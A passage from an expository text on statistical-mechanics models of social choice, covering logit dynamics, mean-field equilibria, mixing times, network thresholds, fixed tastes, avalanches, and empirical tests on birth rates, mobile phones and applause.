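To see why, let βJ = 2 with no bias in the example of Ruth and Omar, and suppose Ruth is on A. When Omar's clock rings, he moves to A with probability 0.982 if he is on B, and to B with probability 0.018 if he is on A. In the Gibbs distribution, both are on A 49.1% of the time, and only Ruth is on A 0.9% of the time. Since 0.491 × 0.018 and 0.009 × 0.982 are both about 0.0088, Omar moves in each direction equally often.

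This property, detailed balance, holds for any two configurations that differ in one person's choice. Under logit choice, the probabilities of moving in the two directions differ by a factor of exp(β × payoff gain). The payoff gain equals the gain in potential, so the Gibbs probabilities of the two configurations differ by the same factor, and the flows between them cancel. The Gibbs distribution therefore stays unchanged as people revise their choices. Because logit choice gives every move a positive probability, no other distribution is stationary, and the distribution over configurations approaches this one from any starting point.

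When everyone has the same precision, detailed balance holds if and only if the game has a potential, as Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues note in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*. Blume and Durlauf infer from detailed balance that, in the long run, the observed sequence of people's choices has the same statistical properties forwards and backwards.

How often Ruth and Omar use the same app depends on whether they revise one at a time. If they revise simultaneously every round, and Ruth is on A while Omar is on B, each will probably copy the other's last choice, so they swap apps and may keep swapping for many rounds. In the long run, they are on different apps half of the time, compared with 1.8% when they revise one at a time. Each app still gets half of the choices. Auletta and colleagues proved that simultaneous revision leaves the average choice unchanged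 on any network that divides into two groups with links only between them, even though the joint distribution can be completely different.

### The mean dynamic

In a large population, the average choice follows a simple equation. During a short time dt, a fraction dt of the people revise. Their old choices have an average of m, and their new choices have an average close to tanh[β(h + Jm)]. The population's average therefore changes at the rate

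dm/dt = tanh[β(h + Jm)] − m

This is the mean dynamic. Its rest points satisfy the Curie–Weiss equation, so they are the QRE of the game. People who respond only to what they currently see can therefore reach the same equilibria as people with correct expectations.

When there are three equilibria, m moves away from the middle one. With βJ = 1.5 and h = 0.05J, the equilibria have 9%, 42% and 94% of the population choosing A. A population that starts with 45% choosing A moves to 94%, while one that starts with 40% moves to 9%.

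To find how quickly a population returns to a stable equilibrium, suppose that m is slightly away from it. The slope of the tanh curve there is βJ(1 − m²), so the difference shrinks in proportion to exp(−t/τ), where

τ = 1/[1 − βJ(1 − m²)]

The relaxation time τ, measured in rounds, equals the social multiplier. Feedback between people increases the effect of a reward, and it also makes a chance majority last longer after its cause has gone.

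Above the critical noise level, a population near an even split returns to it with relaxation time τ = 1/(1 − βJ). This time is 5 rounds at βJ = 0.8 and 100 rounds at βJ = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at βJ = 1. Physicists call this critical slowing down. At the critical point, the mean dynamic is approximately dm/dt = −m³/3, so an initial majority fades as √(3/(2t)). The average choice m is still about 0.12 after 100 rounds and 0.012 after 10,000.

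### The short run and the long run

The mean dynamic and the Gibbs distribution seem to give conflicting predictions. With no bias and βJ = 1.5, a population with 93% on B stays there forever under the mean dynamic, but under the Gibbs distribution it spends half of its time with a majority on A.

The mean dynamic and the Gibbs distribution apply over different lengths of time. Blume and Durlauf state a theorem that, over any fixed period, the largest gap between the actual average and the solution of the mean dynamic goes to zero as the population grows. Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, likewise describes the mean dynamic as a good approximation over finite time horizons. The Gibbs distribution applies when we instead fix the population size and let time go to infinity.

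Random revisions can quickly move a population away from the unstable equilibrium. Suppose that βJ = 1.5 and that N = 1,000,000 people are split evenly between the two apps. The mean dynamic stays at m = 0, but random revisions soon produce an imbalance of about 0.001, which then grows in proportion to exp[(βJ − 1)t]. A clear majority emerges after roughly ln N/[2(βJ − 1)] ≈ 14 rounds.

Leaving a majority takes far longer, because many people must happen to choose against the majority at about the same time. Under the Gibbs distribution, the probability of an average choice of m is roughly proportional to exp[N × G(m)], where G is free utility per person divided by T. With no bias and βJ = 1.5, G is 0.808 at either majority, where m = ±0.859, and 0.693 at the even split. To switch majorities, the population has to pass through the even split, so the barrier is the difference between these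 values, about 0.115 per person.

The waiting time grows as exp(0.115N), which gives about 100,000 rounds for 100 people and about 10⁵⁰ rounds for 1,000. These figures leave out a factor, here between 10 and 20, that does not grow exponentially with N. Including it raises the average wait for 100 people to one or two million rounds, which would be several thousand years if people reconsidered their app once a day.

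A bias toward A lowers the barrier to leaving the B majority and raises the barrier to leaving the A majority. With h = 0.05J, the barriers are about 0.058 and 0.186 per person, respectively. For 100 people, the exponentials of the total barriers are about 330 and 120 million, so a group this small moves to A fairly soon and seldom returns. For 1,000 people, even the easier move takes more than 10²⁵ rounds.

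### Mixing times

The mixing time is how long the distribution of choices takes to get close to the Gibbs distribution from the worst starting point. Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007), in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, found how it grows with the population size N when there is no bias. They measure time in single revisions, so dividing their results by N converts them to rounds.

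| Noise level | Mixing time in rounds | With a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Above critical, βJ = 0.8 | ln N/[2(1 − βJ)] | about 35 |
| Critical, βJ = 1 | of order √N | of order 1,000 |
| Below critical, βJ = 1.5 | exponential in N | of order exp(115,000) |
| Below critical, kept to one majority | of order ln N | tens |

The mean dynamic explains the first two results. Above the critical noise level, the average of an initially unanimous population shrinks as exp[−(1 − βJ)t]. It reaches the size of ordinary random fluctuations, which are of order 1/√N, after ln N/[2(1 − βJ)] rounds. At the critical point, the average shrinks only as 1/√t. The fluctuations are larger, of order N^(−1/4), and the average reaches their size after about √N rounds.

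Above the critical level, convergence to the Gibbs distribution is also abrupt. The distance stays near its maximum for most of the mixing time, then drops almost to zero within a few rounds.

For the last row of the table, Levin and colleagues changed the process so that B could never have a majority, by reversing everyone's choice whenever a revision would give it one. The mixing time fell from exponential to logarithmic. So below the critical noise level, a population quickly settles into typical behaviour for one majority, and only the switch to the other majority is slow. Physicists call such a long-lived state metastable.

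*The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (Ding, Lubetzky and Peres, 2008) studies how one regime turns into the next. Just below the critical noise level, the barrier is about ¾(βJ − 1)² per person. In a group of N people, it has little effect until βJ − 1 is well above 1/√N. For 100 people at βJ = 1.1, the total barrier is less than 1, so the majority often switches sides. For a million people at βJ = 1.01, it is roughly 75, and the majority would in practice never switch, although it is only 59%.

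### Vanishing noise and growing populations

Economists often study what happens to a population of fixed size as noise goes to zero. The Gibbs distribution then concentrates on the configurations with the highest potential, so if A has a small advantage, everyone uses A almost all of the time. This outcome is stochastically stable, meaning that its long-run probability does not vanish with the noise. In this game, the stochastically stable outcome is the risk-dominant one.

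Suppose that ten people care equally about matching each other, and that h = 0.05J. Unanimity on A is exp(βJ) times as likely as unanimity on B, which is about 7 times at βJ = 2 and 22,000 times at βJ = 10. But a population at B must lose about 5J of potential to reach an even split, so the wait grows as exp(5βJ) and is around 10²² rounds at βJ = 10. The model therefore predicts A with near certainty only when βJ is so large that a population starting at B would take far too long to get there.

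Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, also warns that the result does not mean people settle on A. With any fixed amount of noise, a finite population returns to large majorities on B infinitely often, though it spends a smaller share of its time there as noise shrinks.

The result does not depend on logit choice when everyone interacts equally with everyone else, but it may when people interact only with neighbours. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, assumed that people usually choose the better option but make mistakes with a small fixed probability, which selects the same outcome. According to Blume and Durlauf, the result depends on the rule treating the two options alike, so that reversing the payoff difference reverses the log-odds.

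Blume also showed that a population can move between equilibria without noise when people respond only to their neighbours. In his model, people live on a square grid and always choose the better app given what their four neighbours use. If h is greater than J/2 but less than J, one neighbour on A is enough to make A better. Two adjacent users of A then never leave it, and everyone on a finite grid eventually uses A. A spreads from a single user with probability 4/5, because that person and the four neighbours are equally likely to revise first, and A disappears only if the single user is first. If everyone responded to the whole population instead, a few users of A in a large population would all go back to B.

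Phase transitions occur in a different limit, where noise stays fixed and the population grows. For values of bias and noise outside the cusp, there is one equilibrium, and the time to get close to it from a given average choice does not grow with N. Inside the cusp, the time to leave either stable equilibrium grows exponentially with N, and in the limit the population keeps whichever majority it started with. Because of the noise, some of the population still chooses the other option, however large N is.

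### When the worse equilibrium disappears

A large population would never replace an old technology with a new one if it had to wait for a chance escape from the status quo. In *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, Kreindler and Young (2011) studied when the switch can happen without that wait. Everyone starts with the old technology, B, and can switch to the new one, A. Two people who both use B get 1 each, two who both use A get 1 + α each, and two who use different technologies get nothing. These payoffs correspond to h = α/4 and J = (2 + α)/4. Selection is fast if the expected number of rounds until half the people use A stays below a limit that does not depend on population size.

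Fast selection requires the equilibrium with a B majority to disappear. The mean dynamic then carries the population past the halfway point without an improbable run of revisions. The same jump occurs at the fold point when a subsidy becomes large enough, except that here the bias is permanent.

Kreindler and Young measure noise by the probability that someone picks A when nobody else uses it, 1/(1 + e^β). They proved that any gain is enough if this probability is at least about 12%, and gave a simple upper bound on the gain needed for lower probabilities. The formula for the fold points gives the exact values.

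| Chance of picking A when nobody uses it | Gain needed for fast selection |
|---|---|
| 12% or more | any |
| 10% | 5% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 1% | 614% |

If A is twice as good as B and the chance is 5%, the share of the population using A rises from zero to half in about 13 rounds under the mean dynamic. Most of those rounds pass with the share between 5% and 20%, because the response curve there is only slightly above the current share.

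The requirement is severe when errors are rare, but slow selection is a problem only for large populations. When the chance of error is 5%, the B equilibrium still exists at a gain of 50%, with a barrier of about 0.011 per person. The exponential is only about 3 for 100 people, so they would soon escape, but it is about 10⁴⁸ for 10,000 people.

In *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (2012), Kreindler and Young showed that selection is fast on any network where people respond only to their neighbours and all have the same number of them, provided the gain is above 83% and the error chance is at least 5%. To prove this, they found the arrangement of A users that gives A the slowest expected growth. If A still grows in that case, no such network can keep the population on B. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) extended this kind of bound to networks where people have different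 numbers of neighbours.

### People who look ahead

Someone choosing an app may care less about who uses it today than about who will use it next year. A mean-field game describes a very large population of such people. Each person chooses a plan based on how they expect the average choice to change over time, and in equilibrium their plans together produce the change they expected.

In the game that Hiura and colleagues study, people left to themselves switch apps at random, at a rate of 1 in each direction. They can raise or lower this rate at a cost, and they continuously gain from being with the majority. The noise level T multiplies the cost of control, so people with a high T mostly let themselves drift. People also discount the future at a rate r. The even split is the only stationary equilibrium until β reaches

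β_c = 2(r + 2)/J

Their J is twice the J used elsewhere here, so in the usual notation the threshold is βJ = r + 2.

The term r + 2 measures how quickly the benefit of a good position runs out. Near an even split, random switching in both directions erases the advantage of being on the larger side at rate 2, and discounting reduces its present value at rate r. An advantage that starts at x per unit of time is therefore worth x/(r + 2) in total. Impatient people have less reason to make an effort to stay with the majority, so sustaining a majority requires lower noise or a stronger interaction.

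Beyond the threshold, the majority grows as the square root of β − β_c, as it does for myopic people. The relaxation time is again inversely proportional to the distance from the threshold.

Höfer and Soner (2024), in *Synchronization Games*, had analysed a very similar game with a different cost of control and found that the majority grows in direct proportion to the distance from the threshold, so the exponent is 1 instead of ½. When the natural switching rate r is 1, the two games have the same threshold. If the interaction is then 1% above it, 57.5% of people are on the majority side in the first game and 50.4% in Höfer and Soner's.

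The difference comes from what people can do once they are on the side they prefer. Hiura and colleagues let people multiply their switching rate by any positive number, with a penalty based on relative entropy, a measure of how far the controlled process departs from the natural one. Suppose A has a small majority. People on B multiply their rate by eᵘ, and people on A multiply theirs by e⁻ᵘ. When the flows balance, m = tanh(u). Because this function is smooth and the two options are symmetric, the first correction to the linear terms is in m³, which gives a square root, as in the Curie–Weiss equation.

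In Höfer and Soner's game, people can add to their natural switching rate but cannot reduce it, and adding a carries a penalty of a²/2. When A has the majority, people on B add to their rate and people on A stay at the natural rate. With a natural rate of 1, the flows balance at m = a/(2 + a). When B has the majority, people on A add to their rate instead, and the formula is the mirror image. The two formulas have the same slope at zero but opposite curvature, which produces a term in m|m|. This term preserves the symmetry but is larger than m³ when m is small. The quadratic penalty contributes another term of the same kind. Balancing (κ − κ_c)m against m|m|, where κ is the strength of the interaction, gives a majority proportional to κ − κ_c. Earlier, shocks with a triangular density produced the same exponent because the density has a corner at its peak.

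Foresight also makes the starting point less decisive. Under the mean dynamic, the initial average determines which majority forms. Höfer and Soner found that this is still true with foresight just beyond the threshold, but that when κ exceeds κ_c + r²/4, a population near the even split has many equilibrium paths. The average may swing from one side to the other several times before settling, and the same initial average can lead to either majority, depending on which path everyone expects. If people do not discount the future and care only about their long-run average cost, there are also equilibria in which the majority changes sides periodically forever.

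## Who interacts with whom

Most people care less about which app the whole city uses than about which one their friends use. On a network, each person i therefore has their own average choice mᵢ, and the QRE condition becomes one equation per person:

mᵢ = tanh[β(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼmⱼ)]

The sum runs over the people whose choices matter to i. Suppose for now that every link has the same strength w, so that Jᵢⱼ = w if i and j are linked and zero otherwise. If everyone has k neighbours, the total interaction strength is J = kw.

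### The eigenvalue threshold

The adjacency matrix of a network has a 1 for every pair of people who are linked and a 0 for every other pair. If each person starts with a positive number and at every step replaces it with the sum of their neighbours' numbers, then in the long run the numbers grow by an average factor of λ per step, where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

Near an even split tanh x is almost x, so without bias each round of substitution replaces mᵢ with βw times the sum of the neighbours' averages. Small departures from the even split therefore grow if

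βwλ > 1

On a connected network, they then lead to an equilibrium in which everyone leans the same way. If βwλ is 1 or less, there is only one equilibrium, whatever the biases. This is because tanh never changes by more than its argument does, so substituting two different sets of averages into the equilibrium equations gives two sets that are closer together. An equilibrium is unchanged by this substitution, so the two original sets cannot both be equilibria.

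In a complete graph of N people, everyone has N − 1 neighbours and λ = N − 1. On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, λ = 2. In both cases λ is the number of neighbours, so the threshold is βJ = 1, as in the Curie–Weiss equation.

Suppose the network is a star, in which Ruth runs a club and its 100 members message only her. Her number passes to each member in one step, and the 100 copies add up when they return to her in the next. Two steps multiply her number by 100, so λ = √100 = 10. The threshold is βw = 0.1, compared with βw = 1 for two people on their own. At βw = 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which Ruth almost always chooses A but each member does so only 60% of the time. Each member has only a weak reason to match Ruth, but her weak reasons to match each of the 100 members add up to a strong one.

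All this assumes that people add up what they gain from each neighbour. If they care about the average of their neighbours instead, each link has strength J divided by the person's number of neighbours, and the threshold is βJ = 1 on every network, including Ruth's club. To see this, take the person with the strongest lean, M. Their neighbours' average lean is at most M, so M can be at most tanh(βJM), which is impossible for a positive M if βJ ≤ 1. Above the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which everyone has the same nonzero lean, which solves the Curie–Weiss equation.

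Whether a model should add or average other people's influence depends on what motivates the person choosing. Someone who counts how many friends an app lets them reach is adding, while someone who wants to fit in is probably averaging. Leonidov and colleagues regard the choice between the two as a convention, which it may be in physics.

### Uniqueness in other network games

Economists have looked for similar conditions in a much wider class of games. In *A Variational Approach to Network Games*, Melo (2018) related the uniqueness of Nash equilibrium to the network's lowest eigenvalue, the strength of interaction and the concavity of payoffs (how quickly the return to changing one's own action diminishes). Melo (2022) studied the uniqueness of QRE in *On the uniqueness of quantal response equilibria and its application to network games*.

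The eigenvalue threshold has the same ingredients. In a QRE, each player maximizes expected payoff plus an entropy term, which makes the sum concave in mᵢ. Its second derivative is −T/(1 − mᵢ²), which is at most −T. Equilibrium is unique if this concavity outweighs the interaction, which for matching means T ≥ wλ. If people wanted to differ from their neighbours, the lowest eigenvalue would replace the largest.

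*Analysis of Equilibria and Strategic Interaction in Complex Networks* (2011) lists a similar condition for games in which people choose amounts and their best responses are linear. These games have a unique Nash equilibrium if the effect of a neighbour's amount on one's own is less than 1/λ. In the binary game, the corresponding effect is βw at an even split and smaller at any other split.

Conditions that cover any payoffs and any number of options are stricter than they need to be for this game. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, studied agents who use Q-learning, the process described earlier in which exploration plays the part of noise. If every link carries the same game, the agents converge to a unique QRE whenever

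T > ½σλ

Here σ measures how far the interests of linked players coincide. It is the largest factor by which the sum of one player's payoff matrix and the transpose of the other's can stretch a vector. For the matching game σ = 4w, so the condition requires twice as much noise as the exact threshold. The condition in Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2025), *Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics in Random Networks*, has no factor of ½ and requires four times as much noise as the exact threshold. On a ring with J = 1, equilibrium is unique from T = 1 upwards, but the two conditions guarantee this only above T = 2 and T = 4 respectively. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they also guarantee that learning converges from any starting point. If each pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game, σ is zero and any positive amount of noise is enough.

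Influence may also run in only one direction. Suppose 100 people want to match Ruth but she ignores them. Nothing they do affects her, so the equilibrium is unique at every noise level. The matrix norm, the most that the matrix can stretch a vector in one step, is still 10, so a test based on it guarantees uniqueness only when βw < 0.1. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (2017) gives a less extreme example, in which a trend-setter influences the others much more than they influence anyone. An older condition guarantees uniqueness there for interaction strengths up to 0.57, and a new one guarantees it up to 0.83.

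### Random networks and hubs

We may know how many contacts people in a city have, even though nobody knows the full network. The simplest random network, the Erdős–Rényi model, links each pair of people independently with probability p. Hussain and colleagues use the fact that when such a network is large, λ is at most the mean number of contacts, p(N − 1), plus a term of order √N. The threshold is then close to the one for a network in which everyone has that mean number of contacts.

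Real networks often have hubs, people with far more contacts than most. To treat them, Leonidov and colleagues use what physicists call the annealed approximation. They replace each possible link with its probability, which for people with kᵢ and kⱼ contacts is kᵢkⱼ/(N⟨k⟩), where ⟨k⟩ is the mean number of contacts. This describes people who know how many contacts they will have but not who those contacts will be. Everyone with k contacts then has the same average choice, tanh[β(h + wkM)], where M is the average choice of a randomly picked contact. People with many contacts are more likely to be picked, in proportion to k, so

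M = Σₖ (kπₖ/⟨k⟩) tanh[β(h + wkM)]

where πₖ is the share of people with k contacts. With no bias and a small M, the right-hand side is βwM⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. The even split therefore stops being the only equilibrium at

βw = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

the mean number of contacts divided by the mean squared number. (The formula printed in *Ising Game on Graphs* has this ratio upside down. If everyone has k contacts, the threshold must be 1/k, but the printed version gives k.)

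The ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is the average number of contacts that a randomly picked contact has. It is larger than the mean because people with many contacts appear on many people's contact lists. Suppose 99% of a large city's residents have 5 contacts each and 1% have 500. The mean is about 10, but the average contact has about 254. The critical βw is about 0.004, compared with 0.1 if everyone had 10 contacts, so lopsided equilibria can exist at up to about 25 times as much noise.

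Most residents would still choose almost evenly between the two options. At βw = 0.01, well past the threshold, the hubs choose A 99% of the time in one of the lopsided equilibria, while people with five contacts choose it 51% of the time. The city as a whole splits about 52 to 48. If the share of people with k contacts falls no faster than k⁻³, the mean square number of contacts grows without limit as the network grows, and the critical βw goes to zero. A population on such a network would have lopsided equilibria at any noise level, but most people could favor one option only very slightly.

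The annealed formula can overestimate the threshold when one person, a hub, has far more contacts than everyone else. A hub and its K contacts form a star, whose largest eigenvalue is √K. Adding the network's other links never lowers the largest eigenvalue, so λ is at least √K. If one person in a city of a million has 10,000 contacts and everyone else has about 10, the annealed threshold is βw ≈ 0.05, but the actual threshold is at most 0.01. Just above the actual threshold, only the hub leans strongly, and its contacts lean slightly.

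### Divided populations

When people care about the average of their neighbours, the network does not affect the equilibria in which everyone behaves alike, but it can add others. Blume and Durlauf give the example of five people on a line with J = 1 and no bias. Let the person in the middle be undecided, the two on the left lean towards B, and the two on the right lean equally towards A. The middle person then sees opposite leans that cancel, so being undecided is consistent. The person at the left end has one neighbour, and that neighbour has two, one of whom is undecided, so

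m₁ = tanh(βm₂) and m₂ = tanh(βm₁/2)

When m₁ is near zero, the two steps together multiply it by β²/2, so the divided equilibrium exists when β > √2. At β = 2√2, Blume and Durlauf find m₁ = −0.987 and m₂ = −0.884. From left to right, the five people then choose A about 1%, 6%, 50%, 94% and 99% of the time.

The division can exist without being stable. If people gradually adjust their expectations towards the averages that those expectations produce, a small lean by the middle person spreads and destroys the division when β is below about 2.46. Above that value, the two sides are firm enough for the division to survive a small lean.

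A ring can have equilibria in which people have different averages, although Blume and Durlauf remark that it cannot. In one stable equilibrium on a ring of six with βJ = 4, two neighbours choose A 98% of the time, the two people opposite them choose it 2% of the time, and the person at each boundary between the pairs chooses it half the time. Such equilibria exist on a ring of six when βJ > 2, and on a ring of twenty when βJ is above about 1.05. Ioannides had already explored them for rings and lines, and called them anisotropic.

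Divisions between larger groups work the same way. If the residents of two towns put 90% of their weight on the average choice in their own town and 10% on the average in the other, then at βJ = 2 one town can have about 95% of people on A while the other has about 95% on B. This division becomes unstable when the weight on the other town rises to about 19%, and it no longer exists at 25%. There is no equilibrium like this when everyone responds to the overall average.

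### Expected choices and observed choices

Ioannides (2006), in *Topologies of social interactions*, examined star, ring and line networks, assuming either that people respond to what they expect their neighbours to choose or that they know what their neighbours have chosen. The difference between the two assumptions is large when each person has few links, because one neighbour's choice can matter a great deal.

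Konno and Ioannides, in *The Exact Solution of Spatial Logit Response Games*, solved the second case on a ring. Players follow logit dynamics and respond only to their two neighbours, so the long-run result is the Gibbs distribution of a one-dimensional Ising model. The exact method works along the ring from one pair of neighbours to the next, multiplying a two-by-two matrix of their unnormalized probabilities for each link. If people care about the average of their two neighbours, so that w = J/2, the average choice on a very long ring is

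m = sinh(βh)/√(sinh²(βh) + exp(−2βJ))

This gives one value of m for every bias and positive noise level, and m = 0 when there is no bias. (The version that Konno and Ioannides write in terms of a payoff table uses half the bias it should, because each player plays two neighbours and collects the private payoff from both games.)

A ring of people who see each other's choices therefore never has a critical noise level. The correlation between two people r places apart is tanh(βJ/2)ʳ. At βJ = 1, where QRE begins to allow a majority, this correlation falls by a factor of e every 1.3 places. At βJ = 3, more than 99% of people choose A in one QRE. People who respond to observed choices instead form alternating runs that average about 21 people, and half of the ring uses each app.

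The response to a small reward differs too. For very small biases, the formula gives m ≈ βh × exp(βJ), so the social multiplier is exp(βJ) instead of 1/(1 − βJ). At βJ = 0.8, the multiplier is about 2.2 rather than 5, and it never becomes infinite.

A ring also does not stay with the higher-paying option in the long run if the other option is risk-dominant, as hare is in the stag hunt described earlier. At a noise level of 0.25, players in one QRE hunt stag 98% of the time, but if they see what their neighbours on a long ring are doing, they eventually hunt it only 0.6% of the time. Konno and Ioannides proved that in such games the probability of choosing the higher-paying option goes to zero as noise vanishes.

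The gap narrows as people have more neighbours. The following table gives the critical values of βJ when each person cares about the average of their neighbours.

| Network | Neighbours | Expected choices (QRE) | Observed choices (Ising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 1 | none |
| Square lattice | 4 | 1 | 1.76 |
| Random network | 4 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Random network | 10 | 1 | 1.12 |
| Random network | 100 | 1 | 1.01 |
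| Complete graph, very large | everyone | 1 | 1 |

The value for the square lattice comes from Onsager's solution. In the random networks everyone has the same number of neighbours, k, and short loops are rare, so influence spreads as it would along the branches of a tree. Crossing one link multiplies it by tanh(βJ/k), and each person then passes it on to k − 1 others. It survives over long distances if

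(k − 1) tanh(βJ/k) > 1

This can never happen with two neighbours, which agrees with the result for the ring. The factor is k − 1 because influence does not go back to the person it came from. In a QRE, influence does go back, because Ruth's average depends on Omar's and his depends on hers, which is how even two people can sustain a lopsided equilibrium.

As Konno and Ioannides write, the mean-field equation approximates their model poorly in low dimensions. But the same equation is exact, even on a ring, for a game in which people choose without seeing their neighbours' choices. At βJ = 1.5 on a square lattice, the QRE with 93% on one app applies if people choose simultaneously and all expect that split. The Ising result, with no overall majority, applies if they keep seeing what their neighbours use and revising their own choices. Konno and Ioannides think it reasonable to assume that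 people who know their neighbours also observe their neighbours' actions. That seems likely for messaging apps, but less likely for a decision that people make once and in private.

### Links and perfect coordination

Wang and colleagues also assume that people respond to observed choices, but they ask how often everyone makes the same choice. In their game, agents decide whether to join a task of difficulty θ. An agent who joins gains 1 − θ for each neighbour who also joins and loses θ for each one who does not. In the notation used here, w = ¼ and h = k(1 − 2θ)/4, so there is no bias when θ = ½.

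They proved that the long-run probability of perfect coordination rises with precision. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, it also rises with that number, so a designer who cannot make agents more precise can give them more links instead. This is partly because payoffs add up across links, so an agent with more links has more at stake. Suppose 20 agents have no bias and βw = 1. On a ring they all agree about 16% of the time, and on a complete graph almost always. If they cared about their neighbours' average choice instead, with βJ = 2 on both networks, the figure for the complete graph would be about 67%, so more links would still help, but by less.

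Wang and colleagues also found that, for a given number of links, coordination is most likely when everyone has the same number of neighbours. They showed this for very noisy agents and, using a Gaussian approximation, for very large networks. In other cases, they showed only that giving everyone the same number of neighbours maximizes a lower bound on the probability of coordination.

Four agents joined in a ring by four links all agree 90% of the time when βw = 1. If the same number of links instead joins three of them in a triangle and ties the fourth to only one of the three, they all agree 83% of the time, because the fourth has little reason to follow the rest. Hubs make it easier for a population to start leaning one way, but when the number of links is limited, they leave other agents with too few links to keep them with the majority.

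## Lasting differences between agents

In the logit dynamics so far, people draw a new random shock each time they choose. But Ruth may use A because she has always liked it, and she may still like it next year. In *Monopoly Market with Externality*, Nadal, Phan and colleagues (2003) compare new shocks with fixed tastes. They trace new shocks to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who thought that a person's judgement of the same thing varies from one occasion to the next. They trace fixed tastes to the economist Daniel McFadden, in whose models tastes differ between people but not over time. Physicists call new shocks annealed disorder and fixed tastes quenched disorder.

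### The same equation from fixed tastes

Suppose that nobody chooses at random, and that person i has a fixed taste θᵢ that adds to the common bias h. This person chooses A whenever h + θᵢ + Jm is positive, so the share choosing A is the share of people whose taste is above −(h + Jm). If tastes follow a logistic distribution, in which a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−2βx)) of people have a taste below x, this share is

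1 / (1 + exp[−2β(h + Jm)])

This is the logit rule again, so the average choice still satisfies m = tanh[β(h + Jm)]. The precision β now measures how similar people's tastes are. The standard deviation of tastes is about 0.91/β, so a wide spread of tastes affects the average choice in the same way as a high noise level.

So we cannot tell the two cases apart from a single count of choices, and in a large population we may not be able to even if we track the average choice over time. If people revise at random moments, those who revise in any short period are a random sample of the population, with its full range of tastes. Their new choices therefore average tanh[β(h + Jm)], and the mean dynamic is the same in both cases.

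Individual histories differ between fresh noise and fixed tastes, even when the totals are the same. At βJ = 1.5 with no bias, a city of a million can have about 930,000 people on A and 70,000 on B in either case. With fresh noise, about 65,000 people move from A to B in each round and as many move back. With fixed tastes, the same 70,000 people use B in every round. Fixed tastes also prevent a group from leaving an equilibrium by chance. A group of 100 with fresh noise changes its majority after one or two million rounds, but with fixed tastes it never does.

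Real populations probably have both fixed differences in taste and random noise in each choice. The average choice m is then the mean of tanh[β(h + θᵢ + Jm)] over all agents' tastes θᵢ. Lee and Lucas expect models with only fixed tastes to suit slow decisions, such as which car to buy or where to live, better than stock trading.

Nadal and colleagues note that fixed tastes and fresh noise generally lead to different equilibria unless everyone responds equally to everyone else. Suppose Ruth and Omar respond only to each other's actual choices, with J = 1, and that Ruth has a taste of 0.5 for A and Omar has an equally strong taste for B. If their tastes are fixed and both start on A or both start on B, neither wants to switch, whereas fresh noise would sometimes make them switch. With fixed tastes, a thousand separate pairs like this would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ stable arrangements. Lee and Lucas find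 that the number of stable equilibria grows exponentially when people with fixed tastes have only a few neighbours each.

### Avalanches

The random-field Ising model describes a magnet in which each spin has its own fixed random field. People with fixed tastes and no noise correspond to this model at zero temperature. Sociologists call this a threshold model, because each person switches to A once enough others have done so. *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* shows that, when everyone responds to the average, models based on utility and models based on psychological pressure both reduce to this form.

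Suppose ten people all use B, and the makers of A slowly raise the payment they offer for switching. Each person needs a certain payment to switch alone, and $1 less for every other person using A.

| Payments needed to switch alone | What happens as the payment rises |
|---|---|
| $10, $12, $14, … $28 | One person switches at $10, another at $11, and so on up to $19 |
| $10, $10.50, $11, … $14.50 | All ten switch at $10 |
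| Five from $10 to $12, five from $18 to $20 | Five switch at $10 and five at $13 |

In the second row, the first person to switch lowers the next person's requirement from $10.50 to $9.50, which the payment already covers. Together, these two switches lower the third person's requirement from $11 to $9, and so on. Physicists call such a chain an avalanche. All ten people return to B together, but only when the payment falls below $5.50. In the first row, tastes are so far apart that each switch needs a further rise in the payment, and each person switches back at the same payment at which they first switched. The gap in the third row splits the shift into two avalanches.

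In a large population, one person's switch to A directly causes an average of βJ(1 − m²) others to switch. The average size of an avalanche therefore equals the social multiplier, which is five when βJ = 0.8 and the population is evenly split. When each switch causes one more on average, avalanches have no typical size, and Bouchaud explains that the frequency of avalanches of size s falls only as s^(−3/2). About 8% of them involve at least 100 people and 0.8% involve at least 10,000. For all the avalanches in a complete shift at the critical interaction strength, Michard and Bouchaud give a power of −9/4, which is steeper because most of these avalanches begin while the population is still some distance from the critical point.

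With logistic tastes, the shift from B to A is smooth if the standard deviation of tastes is more than about 0.91J. If it is less, a large part of the population switches in one avalanche. The earlier subsidy example, in which A's share jumped from 21% to 96%, also applies to people with fixed tastes. In a city of a million, the jump is a single avalanche of about 750,000 people, set off by one person's switch.

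### Birth rates, mobile phones and applause

Michard and Bouchaud looked for imitation in three kinds of data. As described earlier, they predicted that the peak speed of a shift is proportional to its width to the power −2/3 near the critical point, but to the power −1 without imitation. They rescaled the data to make the total change the same in every case, calculated the rate of change, and fitted a bell curve plus a constant to its peak.

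| Data | Cases | Fitted power |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rates, 1950–2000 | 12 European countries | −0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Mobile phones in use, 1994–2003 | 5 European countries | −0.62 ± 0.07 |
| Applause after performances | 17 recordings | −0.64 ± 0.07 |

(The abstract and conclusion of their paper swap the first two values.)

Birth rates fell abruptly in West Germany and much more gradually in Portugal. Michard and Bouchaud argue that the arrival of the contraceptive pill could not by itself explain this difference. Mobile phone use grew fastest at nearly the same time in all five countries, around the spring of 2000, but Germany's growth was again concentrated in the shortest period. The applause came from two audiences of about a thousand people, who each heard 11 performances in the same Paris studio. Some applause took more than ten seconds to die away, but two endings took less than a second.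 Michard and Bouchaud regard such abrupt endings as strong support for the model, which predicts a jump when imitation is strong enough.

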